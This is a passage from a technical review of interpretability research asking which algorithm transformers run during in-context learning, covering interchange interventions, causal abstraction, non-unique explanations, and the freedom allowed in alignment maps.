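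Other researchers have intervened on attention heads to find which ones carry information from the examples. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the small language model Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word was correct, so the preference served only as a readout.

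They selected between 1 and 12 heads for each of four ways of ordering the symbols. Setting these heads' outputs to zero at the end of the prompt removed 65.5–91.6% of the effect, compared with 2.0–6.9% for random heads from the same layers. They also replaced the outputs with their averages from prompts with the opposite count. This replacement scored 0.76 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that the preference moved as far as the real change in counts would move it. They then tested eight heads, chosen using only symbols, on a task of judging which of two states more written reports supported. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

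These heads evidently carry information about the balance of evidence, but many algorithms depend on such information. A plain count can't fully explain the preference, because rearranging the same symbols changed it by 0.32 to 1.85 in log-odds. Li and colleagues don't claim to have identified an algorithm.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient (2026)* describes in-context learning as a form of policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the rewards that follow them. The paper identifies attention heads that specialise in scores in five language models. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.5 strengthened the correlation between scores and changes in the models' output probabilities by 15–23%, and multiplying them by 0.5 reduced it by 31–42%. The same changes to random heads altered the correlation by no more than 4%.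 This supports the claim that the identified heads help the model weight information by score. It doesn't show that the algorithm is policy gradient, because any method that gives more weight to high-scoring examples would produce a correlation of this kind.

### Interventions closer to the procedure

Gibson and colleagues went beyond swapping task vectors and traced how information moves between the parts of their networks. For each connection, they replaced the vector that one component passes to another with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the prediction changed. With minor alterations, networks restricted to the connections that mattered retained much of their performance.

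In the generalising networks, the tracing and the attention patterns support a two-step procedure. The first attention layer copies each state to the next position, so that each position holds a record of the previous state. The second attention layer attends to positions where the recorded state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. For the sequence 3, 5, 2, 3, 8, 3, the current state is 3. The positions holding 5 and 8 each have a record of 3, so the network predicts 5 and 8 with equal probability. The memorising networks also attend to the previous state in the first layer, but their second layer averages over the whole sequence.

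This is evidence about procedure because it concerns the steps that lead to an estimate. Removing a connection shows that the network depends on it, but not exactly what passes through it. A swap would test a more specific prediction. If an experimenter changed the record at the position holding 2 from 5 to 3, the network should count 2 as another state that follows 3, and predict 5, 2 and 8 with probability one third each.

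Checking the networks' outputs against ideal predictions would not have revealed this procedure. Gibson and colleagues found in a simplified model that the averaging circuit from the memorising networks can also generalise optimally, given a suitable architecture. They also intervened on training. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the number of chains needed before networks generalised, and feeding networks the true identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. They conclude that the two procedures compete during training and that the one that forms faster tends to win.

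#### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

A regression residual tells gradient descent how to change its estimate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, has a similar error signal. The learner keeps a value Q for each action in each state, an estimate of the total future reward. After an action, it computes

δ = reward + γ × (best value in the next state) − Q,

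where γ discounts later rewards, and then adds αδ to Q, where α is the learning rate. If Q is 4, the reward is 0, the best next value is 10 and γ is 0.9, then δ is 5. With α = 0.2, Q rises to 5.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B. In their first task, the model chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. It improved over 30 rounds. A TD learner fitted its choices better than a learner that considers only immediate rewards, but this comparison used only the model's behaviour.

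The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of a fitted learner. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, the model did significantly worse and its behaviour resembled TD learning less. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not reduce this resemblance. Setting the TD feature to a negative value made later features correlate less with both TD errors and Q-values.

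They repeated the test on two other tasks. In the first, the model had to predict the moves of a TD learner on a 5 × 5 grid. Removing four features whose correlation with the TD error was at least 0.75 clearly reduced its accuracy, while removing the least correlated features had little effect on it. In the second, the model had to predict the next step of a random walk on a graph, with no rewards. Removing one feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

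The work gives more direct evidence about procedure than most, because a TD error is a quantity the algorithm uses to compute its estimates, rather than an estimate itself. Demircan and colleagues showed that interfering with the feature damages performance and later representations. They did not swap in TD errors from other prompts or show that the values change by the amounts TD learning predicts. In the example, setting δ to zero should leave Q at 4, and inserting an error of −5 from another prompt should lower it to 3.

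The control is also weaker than it could be, because a feature with almost no correlation to the TD error may not matter to the task at all. On the grid, Llama's features also correlated strongly with the error signal of a learner that considers only immediate rewards, so removing the TD features could have removed information about reward that many algorithms need. Features that track reward but not the TD error would have made a better comparison. The random walk makes a loss of reward information a less likely explanation because it had no rewards. There, the best feature correlated at 0.60 with the TD error, while the best correlation with a simpler surprise signal was only 0.18. However, the correlation with the TD error soon recovered in the layers after the removal, so later layers may have recomputed it.

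### The missing swap in regression

A brief search found no published study that swaps regression residuals, gradients, iterates, preconditioners or approximate inverses in a trained regression transformer, though one may exist. Von Oswald and colleagues give evidence for gradient descent, and Fu and colleagues give evidence for a second-order method. This evidence comes from outputs, sensitivities, weights and layerwise readouts. Yan and colleagues did intervene on regression networks, but only on the estimate.

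Repeating an intervention on the estimate at successive layers could test which procedure the model runs. For the one-dimensional base prompt with S = 1, b = 5 and η = 0.2, the prediction is 2.952 after either four gradient steps or two Newton rounds. A source prompt with the same inputs but labels of zero has estimates that are all zero. Under gradient descent, inserting the source's estimate after the first, second, third or fourth step changes the prediction to 2.44, 1.8, 1 or 0, respectively. Under Newton's iteration, inserting it after the first round leaves the prediction at 2.952, and only replacing the final estimate changes the prediction to 0.

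The experimenter would need a network trained on many weight vectors, since one trained on three can memorise them. They would also need to find the estimate at each layer, which may mean rewriting the residuals at every token. If the effect grew with depth by the predicted amounts, that would be good evidence for gradient descent. If it appeared only at the end, that would fit either Newton's iteration or a network that kept recomputing its estimate from the examples.

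## Why can several algorithms fit the same network?

Even if the experiment just described produced exactly the effects that gradient descent predicts, other descriptions of the network would still be accurate. Some would give the same account in less detail or in different coordinates, and these would not conflict with it. But a description that names a different algorithm might pass its own swap tests equally well. In that case, the successful test of gradient descent would not justify calling it *the* algorithm the network runs.

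### Descriptions at different levels

The table lists five descriptions of a regression transformer like the one von Oswald and colleagues constructed, from least to most detailed.

| Level | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input-output rule | the prediction for every prompt | everything inside the network |
| Final estimate | a weight vector w that the network applies to the query | how the network finds w |
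| Iterates | estimates w_1, w_2, ..., each computed from the one before | where and in what form the network holds them |
| Residuals | the number y_i − w_k·x_i at each token after each layer | how the attention heads divide up the work |
| Attention heads | the sum that each head computes | how the trained matrices produce that sum |

If a description of the network is true, the less detailed descriptions above it are also true. If every token holds its regression residual and every layer updates it by the rule in the construction, then the estimates w_k that produce those residuals follow the gradient descent rule. The last w_k is the final estimate, which determines the prediction for every query.

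The implications don't hold in reverse. Newton's iteration can reach the same final estimate without using the iterates. A network can store the iterates as whole vectors, each at its own token, instead of as residuals. Two heads that each take half a step produce the same residuals as one head that takes the whole step.

Causal models of the same network have more complicated rules when they have fewer variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the two extremes. A causal model can have a single hidden variable whose rule is the entire network, or it can have a variable for every neuron, perhaps a billion of them, with a simple operation as each rule.

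A more detailed description also makes more predictions. In the earlier prompt with the examples (1, 5) and (1, 5), two steps with η = 0.2 give a prediction of 3.2, and both residuals are 3 after the first step. If an experimenter then sets the second residual to 0, the residual description predicts a second step of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and an answer of 2.6. The iterate description makes no prediction for this intervention, because no iterate gives two identical examples different residuals.

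Two descriptions can sound like rivals when they differ only in level. *Gradient descent in activation space*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains one such case. For a linear model, changing the weights by Δw and subtracting Δw·x_i from every label leave the same residuals, since

y_i − (w + Δw)·x_i = (y_i − Δw·x_i) − w·x_i.

It is therefore true of the construction both that the network updates an implicit model and that it updates its data. The essay also points out that one gradient step for a linear model is just one matrix multiplication. This is also true, but it is less informative. For a fixed set of examples, the prediction is a linear function of the query, and the gradient description also includes how that function depends on the examples.

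"It computes ridge regression" and "it takes gradient steps" can both hold for the same reason. Suppose a network takes gradient steps on the ridge loss, which adds the penalty λ|w|² to the squared error. Each step is

w_{k+1} = w_k + η(b − (S + λI) w_k).

On the earlier prompt with two examples, with λ = 1 and η = 0.3, the first two gradient steps give (1.5, 0.9) and (1.38, 0.81). Further steps converge to the ridge solution, (1.4, 0.8). So Akyürek and colleagues' evidence that a transformer's answers follow ridge regression is compatible with the transformer taking gradient steps. The two claims would conflict if the network took its steps on the plain squared error and ran them to convergence, because it would then predict 5 for the query (2, 1), whereas ridge regression predicts 3.6.

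### The same algorithm in other coordinates

Two descriptions on the same level can also be one algorithm written in two ways. Preconditioned gradient descent and plain gradient descent on rescaled inputs, mentioned earlier, are such a pair. To see why, let A be a fixed symmetric preconditioner with positive eigenvalues, and let B be its square root, so that BB = A. Define new inputs z_i = B x_i and new weights v_k = B^{-1} w_k. Then v_k·z_i = w_k·x_i, so both versions leave the same residuals r_{k,i}. Plain gradient descent on the new inputs, with a step size of 1, is

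v_{k+1} = v_k + Σ r_{k,i} z_i.

Multiplying both sides by B gives

w_{k+1} = w_k + A Σ r_{k,i} x_i,

which is the preconditioned step.

For example, let A multiply the first coordinate of the gradient by 0.25 and leave the second unchanged. On the prompt with two examples, the first preconditioned iterate is (1.25, 3), which predicts 5.5 for the query (2, 1). The equivalent plain version halves the first coordinate of every input, so the query becomes (1, 1). Its first iterate is (2.5, 3), which also predicts 5.5. Both versions leave residuals of 0.75 and −1.25.

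The residuals therefore don't distinguish the two versions. Both versions also converge at the same speed, because that speed depends on the eigenvalues of AS in one and of BSB in the other, and these matrices have the same eigenvalues (here about 1.31 and 0.19). Sun and Toneva make the general point that changing a variable's coordinates, together with the rule that computes it, gives a new causal model that describes the network equally well.

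However, if the network computes A from the prompt, calling the algorithm plain gradient descent omits a variable that an experimenter could swap. And if A has a skew-symmetric part, as in Ott's networks, no such change of coordinates removes it, because BB^T is symmetric for every matrix B.

### Rival algorithms that both pass

Descriptions conflict more seriously when they have the same level of detail and neither is a translation of the other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases systematically. They call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

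The main example is a tiny network trained on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search almost exhaustively. Many logical formulas compute XOR, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

Méloux and colleagues first tested two candidate algorithms by interchange intervention, trying every way of assigning the algorithms' variables to sets of units. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1. In total, 159 mappings were perfect, even after the researchers discarded any mapping contained in a broader one.

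They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits and listed every way to read each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with their activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average. For example, if a unit's activation is 0 when no inputs are active, about 1 when one is active and 2 when both are, a threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. With two readings per unit, six units would allow 64 combinations. These readings did not have to pass interchange interventions, so the 159 mappings are more relevant here.

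#### How two algorithms can both score 1

A toy network (not one of theirs) shows how this can happen. Its first layer computes p = x1 + 2·x2 and q, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. In the second layer, l is 1 if p = 1 and q = 0, and r is 1 if p is at least 2 and q = 0. The output is 1 if l or r is 1.

| x1, x2 | p | q | l | r | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
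| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula "at least one, but not both" correctly predicts the output after every swap in the first layer, if p stands for "at least one" and q for "both". For example, if we copy p = 3 from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), r becomes 1 and the network outputs 1, as predicted. The other formula correctly predicts the output after every swap in the second layer, if l and r stand for its two one-sided checks. Copying l = 1 from (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) gives 1, as predicted.

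Neither formula is a less detailed version of the other, but both simplify the full network, which computes one pair of variables and then the other. The network runs both algorithms, so a successful test of one doesn't rule out the other. Some of the 159 mappings may be related in this way. But two algorithms can't both score 1 if they use the same units and predict different outputs for the same swap.

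A regression transformer could be a similar hybrid, with early layers that refine an approximate inverse M and later layers that take gradient steps with M as the preconditioner. Swapping the approximate inverse would succeed in the early layers, and swapping the iterate in the later ones. An experimenter who tried only one of these swaps would identify only half of the algorithm.

#### Does the problem shrink in larger networks?

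Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five units per hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. Excluding networks for which the search found nothing, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

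Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three units per hidden layer, the number of interpretations fell significantly as the number of gates increased to four, with no significant change beyond that. The researchers had expected such a network to use its units more efficiently, leaving fewer unused parts to interpret.

In-context regression may be less ambiguous than XOR, because the network must answer correctly for a continuous range of weight vectors and each swap predicts a number instead of a 0 or a 1. But a transformer also has far more room for redundant computation than the small XOR network. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and nobody has done the equivalent count for a transformer.

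#### Does the explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. If it is meant to predict or control a network, several explanations can serve equally well, and they interpret the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues over dormant pathways in this light. If uniqueness does matter, they argue, the existing tests need additional criteria. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an algorithm. They suggest combining several kinds of evidence and using stricter versions of causal abstraction, which would account for every part of the network.

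It may be impossible to narrow the candidates to one algorithm. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics treat different quantities as basic but make the same experimental predictions. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration differ from this case because interchange interventions can distinguish them.

How far we need to narrow down the algorithm depends on the claim. We can predict a network's answers on familiar prompts without knowing whether it computed them with gradient steps or Newton iterations. But to claim that the network contains an optimizer, we need to know how it finds its estimate, and we can't learn that from a description of the final estimate alone.

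### Descriptions that fit by construction

An algorithm can also fit a network because it would fit any network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer layer is equivalent to a change in the layer's weights. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network, and let a_0 and a_C be the attention outputs at the query without and with the examples. (This is the simplest version, in which the attention output goes straight into the feed-forward network.) Define

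ΔW = W(a_C − a_0) a_0^T / |a_0|².

Then (W + ΔW) a_0 = W a_C, so the layer with altered weights and no examples gives the same output as the original layer with the examples.

For instance, let W be the single row (1, 2), with a_0 = (1, 0) and a_C = (3, 1). With the examples, W a_C = 5. The formula gives ΔW = (4, 0), and applying the altered row (5, 2) to a_0 also gives 5. The change (4, 7) would work too, because the second entry of a_0 is zero. Dherin and colleagues make the answer unique by choosing the smallest change that works, but that choice is a mathematical convention, not a finding about the network.

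The network never computes ΔW. Dherin and colleagues describe the computation with altered weights as one "never performed on the hardware". They confirmed the identity in a 10-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. This agreement checks the algebra and the numerical precision, but it isn't evidence that the network updates weights, because the two would agree whatever the network computed.

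The same holds for the claim that these implicit updates follow gradient descent. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight matrices, and Dherin and colleagues show that each change is a gradient step on a certain loss. But they point out that any sequence of changes has this property, because we can always find such losses once we know the changes. For example, with a step size of 1, moving a weight w from 3 to 7 is a gradient step on the loss −4w, and moving it from 7 to 2 is a gradient step on the loss 5w.

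The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and also for recurrent networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to every token position and to more realistic transformer blocks. This generality makes the theorem stronger but less useful for identifying an algorithm, because we can't learn what training produced from a description that also fits untrained networks. An experimenter also can't swap ΔW between runs, because no hidden state contains it.

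Dherin and colleagues offer evidence beyond the identity. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the implicit update is one ordinary gradient step on the squared error, much as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. They also fine-tuned a trained regression transformer on the examples in its prompt. The implicit and explicit updates reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. The updates could have differed, so their similarity is informative. However, changes that improve a model may resemble one another whatever mechanism produces them, an objection that *Gradient descent in activation space* raises to a similar comparison by Dai and colleagues.

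#### Can any program be called an optimizer?

A related objection is that any program can be described as an optimizer. The LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes this objection from nostalgebraist, a commenter responding to claims that von Oswald and colleagues had found mesa-optimizers. For any program, we can choose a function that is largest when the program does exactly what it does, and then say that the program optimizes that function. For example, a program that always prints 7 maximises −(output − 7)². To avoid this, nostalgebraist would require an optimizer to be able to adapt when its objective changes. The transformers fail this test because they take the gradient step for squared error and contain no general procedure for taking gradients.

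A gradient step on the absolute error, for instance, would use only the sign of each residual. The linear attention layer multiplies each input by the residual itself, so the squared error is built into the computation. The objection therefore has force against the claim that these networks are general optimizers. It has much less force, as nostalgebraist accepts, against the claim that they take gradient steps on squared error. In that claim, the loss is specified in advance and is the same for every prompt, whereas Dherin and colleagues' general losses depend on what the network has already done. The claim also predicts a definite number after each swap.

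### What independently trained networks share

When several algorithms fit the same network, one response is to look for features that recur across networks. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that a single network's circuits may be accidents of its training run, so an explanation should describe what separately trained networks have in common.

Schiffman's method searches for a small subspace of the hidden state, called the algorithmic core. It selects directions in which the hidden state varies across inputs and in which changes affect the relevant outputs. It then tests whether the network still performs the task when only the core remains, and whether it fails when the core is removed.

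In the simplest experiment, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different random seeds on the same four-state Markov chain. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional hidden state, and the cores lay at nearly right angles to one another. Yet a linear map could convert one network's core states into another's with an average correlation of about 0.99. Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts each core state from the previous one. Its eigenvalues, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates, closely matched those of the chain's transition matrix.

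The match in eigenvalues is limited evidence about the algorithm, because it could also arise in a network that merely gave each of the four states its own position in a three-dimensional space. As the sequence moved from state to state, the positions would follow the chain's transition probabilities, and a matrix fitted to them would have the same eigenvalues. The match would then reflect the data as much as anything the network computes from it.

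A second experiment shows that whether networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Schiffman trained three transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. A network can do this by representing numbers as angles, so that adding 1 rotates the angle by k/53 of a full turn. Any k from 1 to 26 works. All three networks learned this method but used different values of k, so they share an algorithm only if its description leaves k unspecified.

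With a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as training continued, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. About the same number of dimensions was still enough to perform the task, but many more had to be removed to destroy performance. A network can therefore accumulate redundant copies of one computation, which may help explain why searches find the same algorithm in several places.

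Schiffman also found cores in six language models. A single direction in each controls whether the model chooses singular or plural verbs, and reversing that direction switches the choice. Schiffman acknowledges that showing that a subspace is necessary, sufficient and controllable does not fully describe a mechanism.

All networks that solve in-context regression must arrive at nearly the same estimate, so a subspace they share could easily reflect only that estimate. Finding it in each network would then be little evidence of how they computed the estimate. Comparing the factors by which the estimate's error shrinks from layer to layer would be more useful, since these are the same in any coordinates. But like Fu and colleagues' layerwise curves, this comparison would measure only the rate of progress, so it would supplement swaps, not replace them. The networks may also not share an algorithm,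 as Anwar and colleagues suspected of larger transformers trained from different seeds.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks have the same interpretation without first specifying that interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To apply this idea, they generate variants of each network that should have the same interpretation, for example by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then measure how well a linear map can translate one network's hidden states into another's. The score is 0 if a network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network. It is 1 if its own variants are closer only half the time, because the comparison then can't distinguish the two networks.

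They tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that use counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method also detected partial similarity.

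Sun and Toneva then compared language models on completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, not necessarily in that order, and the average between the families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

The test on language models is less reliable than the one on lists. For the lists, the 100 variants of each algorithm had different numbers of layers, heads and dimensions. For the language models, the variants were copies of one model with unused attention heads altered. These copies share most of their weights, so a model may be closer to its own copies than to a different model that runs the same algorithm in another form. A low score could therefore reflect a difference in encoding rather than in algorithm, though the high scores within each family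 show that this doesn't always happen.

The choice of variants also determines how finely the comparison distinguishes networks. If almost any change counts as preserving the interpretation, all networks that give the same answers are equivalent, while if no change does, only networks with identical computations are. The freedom allowed in the alignment map raises a similar problem. Sun and Toneva add that a high score doesn't show which interpretation the networks share.

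In regression, reference networks with known algorithms could fill that gap. An experimenter could build one set of networks from von Oswald and colleagues' construction and another from Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's iteration, varying the number of heads, the coordinates and the unused dimensions within each set. If a trained transformer were indistinguishable from one set and clearly different from the other, the experimenter could use swaps to test directly whether it runs that set's algorithm. A transformer that resembled neither set might still run one of the two algorithms in a form the reference networks did not include.

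## How much freedom may the mapping between network and algorithm have?

Every swap test depends on an alignment map, and DAS searches only over rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction for regression, no single rotation can transfer the iterate, which is a reason to allow other maps. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map may be any invertible function, almost any network passes the test for any algorithm that solves its task. An experimenter who allows only rotations may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if every map is allowed, the test can no longer rule anything out.

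### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

In the theorem, the experimenter applies an invertible function to all the hidden states of a layer, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, and applies the inverse function. DAS does the same, using a rotation as the invertible function. The inserted values must come from real prompts, possibly after earlier swaps. The theorem needs five assumptions.

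- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different prompts never produce the same hidden states.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's hidden states makes the network give it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in a compatible order. Each variable gets its own unit, variables that depend on others come in later layers, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
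- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they argue it usually holds in practice. The fifth limits the result to algorithms that give the same answers as the network on unaltered prompts, so even an unrestricted map can't align an accurate regression network with ridge regression that uses a badly chosen λ.

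The proof constructs the map in two steps, starting with the hidden states that real prompts produce. Each of these states identifies its prompt, because no layer loses information. The map gives each state new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the state. The coordinate assigned to a variable therefore determines that variable's value, since one could use the coordinate to look up the prompt and then run the algorithm on that prompt.

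The second step deals with swaps, which combine one coordinate from the source with the others from the base. The combination normally matches no real prompt, but it still identifies both prompts, so it determines the answer the algorithm would give after the matching swap. The inverse map sends the combination to a hidden state from which the network gives that answer. Each answer has uncountably many such states, because small enough changes to a hidden state don't alter the answer. Only countably many combinations need a state, so each can have a different one and the map stays invertible.

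The network passes every interchange test because the map already computes the algorithm's answer. The network only has to convert a suitable hidden state into an output.

### A Newton network that passes as gradient descent

Regression prompts consist of real numbers, so in theory they violate the first assumption. A computer's finite precision makes the possible prompts finite in number, but it does the same to the hidden states, so the second step of the proof no longer works as written. The hidden states probably still have enough room to encode the prompt. For a prompt with 40 examples, each layer of Garg and colleagues' network holds 20,736 numbers, while the prompt contains only 860. This makes a finite version of the theorem plausible but doesn't prove it.

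To see the danger for regression, though, we don't need the theorem. We can write down a map that makes a network running Newton's iteration look as if it runs gradient descent. In the earlier one-dimensional example with η = 0.2 and the query x = 1, suppose that a layer holds S, b and a spare number c, which is zero on every prompt and which later layers ignore. The later layers perform one Newton round from M_0 = 0.2 and predict

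(0.4 − 0.04S) b.

For the base prompt, with S = 1 and b = 5, this gives 1.8. As before, inserting w_1 = 3 should raise the prediction to 3.4 only if the network runs gradient descent.

The map describes the hidden state by S, b and w_1 instead of S, b and c. To insert a new w_1 while nominally keeping S and b, its inverse writes these values into the network:

b' = (w_1 + 0.2(b − S w_1)) / (0.4 − 0.04S) and c = w_1 − 0.2b.

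On an unaltered prompt, w_1 is 0.2b, so b' equals b, c is zero, and the map changes nothing. For the swap, b' is 3.4/0.36, or about 9.44, and c is 2. The network multiplies b' by 0.36 and predicts 3.4, the same value gradient descent would give. The map is invertible and works for all real values of b and w_1 and for any S below 10, the range in which gradient descent converges with this step size.

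The numerator of b' is the second gradient step. So the map takes the step the network was supposed to take, then finds the moment vector that makes Newton's iteration give the same answer. Swapping w_1 was the best test for telling the two algorithms apart, but it can't distinguish them under this map.

A rotation can achieve some of this. When the base and the source both have S = 1, a rotation that mixes b with the spare coordinate can transfer exactly 4/9 of the difference in b. If the source has b = 15, this moves the base's b from 5 to 9.44 and the prediction to 3.4. But the fraction needed, (1 − 0.2S)/(2 − 0.2S), depends on the inputs. The base (2, 5), (0, 0) has S = 4 and b = 10. Under gradient descent, inserting w_1 = 3 should give 2.6, but the rotation that worked for S = 1 gives 2.93. Pairs of prompts with equal inputs are therefore a safe test of gradient descent only if the inputs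 vary from one pair to the next.

### Which maps a search can find

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a search can find it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the map in their proof as "a form of extreme overfitting". They therefore ran experiments to see what a search finds in practice, using three kinds of map. The simplest assigned individual units to variables, and the second was linear, as in DAS. The third was a reversible neural network, which stays invertible throughout training because every layer can be undone exactly.

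They first repeated Geiger and colleagues' 2023 experiment on hierarchical equality. IIA for the both-equalities and left-equality algorithms again fell sharply by the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The apparent loss of the equalities in later layers therefore depends on the kind of map.

They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% for the both-equalities algorithm, although these networks had learned nothing. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

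The first-object algorithm stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map, so in practice even a flexible search doesn't align every network with every algorithm. This seems to conflict with the theorem, but the likely reason is that the reversible network was too small to express the map in the proof. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted over 99% of them, but when trained on 1.28 million, it stayed below about 55% even on those. The hidden states did retain the first object, or nearly did, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. However, a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the object. In the first layer, inputs with the same two equalities could have states only about 0.0006 apart, while the closest states from inputs with different equalities were about 0.011 apart.

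#### Language models that can't do the task

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, the position of the repeated name.

Only the two larger models learned this task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was nearly perfect when the weights were random. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. Linear maps came close to that level only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

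A map can pass these tests even when the model fails at the task, because every test includes a swap, so the model is never required to compute the answer from an unaltered state. The map is itself a neural network, trained on a million swaps with the algorithm's answers as targets, so it can learn the task and pass the result to the model.

These scores came from sentences that the search hadn't seen, so testing on new sentences wasn't enough to expose the problem. But the names in those sentences had appeared in the search. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still aligned perfectly under a non-linear map and fairly well under a linear one. Apparently, the maps for the random model had learned something about particular names, while those for the trained model could use a distinction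 already present in the model that held for any name.

### Restrictions and their costs

The best evidence for allowing only linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three equalities, A, B and C, where the answer is True if B holds and at least one of A and C holds. One algorithm uses "A and B" and "B and C" as its intermediate variables, and the other uses B and "A or C". They trained a network so that groups of units in its second layer behaved like the variables of the first algorithm. Linear maps in that layer gave an IIA of about 1 for the first algorithm and 0.75 for the second. In a network trained to run the second algorithm, they gave about 1 for the second and 0.65 for the first. Non-linear maps gave an IIA close to 1 for both algorithms in both networks, so their scores couldn't show which algorithm a network was trained to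 run.

Linear maps had an advantage in this experiment because the training had forced each variable into its own group of units. A network trained without that constraint may encode variables in ways that linear maps can't capture. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude. They know of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear encoding, though this may be partly because most researchers search with linear maps. The restriction to linear maps is already a problem for regression, since a search over rotations would reject von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

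Another option is to penalise complexity, so that a simple map with a slightly lower IIA is preferred to a complicated one with a perfect score. This requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who used probes faced the same question and never settled it. They tried measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and choosing probes with short descriptions. Sutter and colleagues feel that the Pythia results support linear encoding, because the linear maps' scores followed the models' accuracy, but admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

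The regression examples show a further difficulty with penalizing complex maps. The correct map for von Oswald and colleagues' construction multiplies the iterate by each input. This is a short formula, but a general-purpose neural network might need many parameters to approximate it, so the map's measured complexity depends on how we write it down. The misleading map for the Newton network is also a short formula, so a preference for short formulas wouldn't rule it out.

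Running the same search on a network with random weights is an easy and useful control. A high score shows that the map can fit the algorithm to a network that has learned nothing. Comparing this score with the trained network's is less straightforward, because training can also make alignment harder. The fully trained Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters scored lower than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder to extract.

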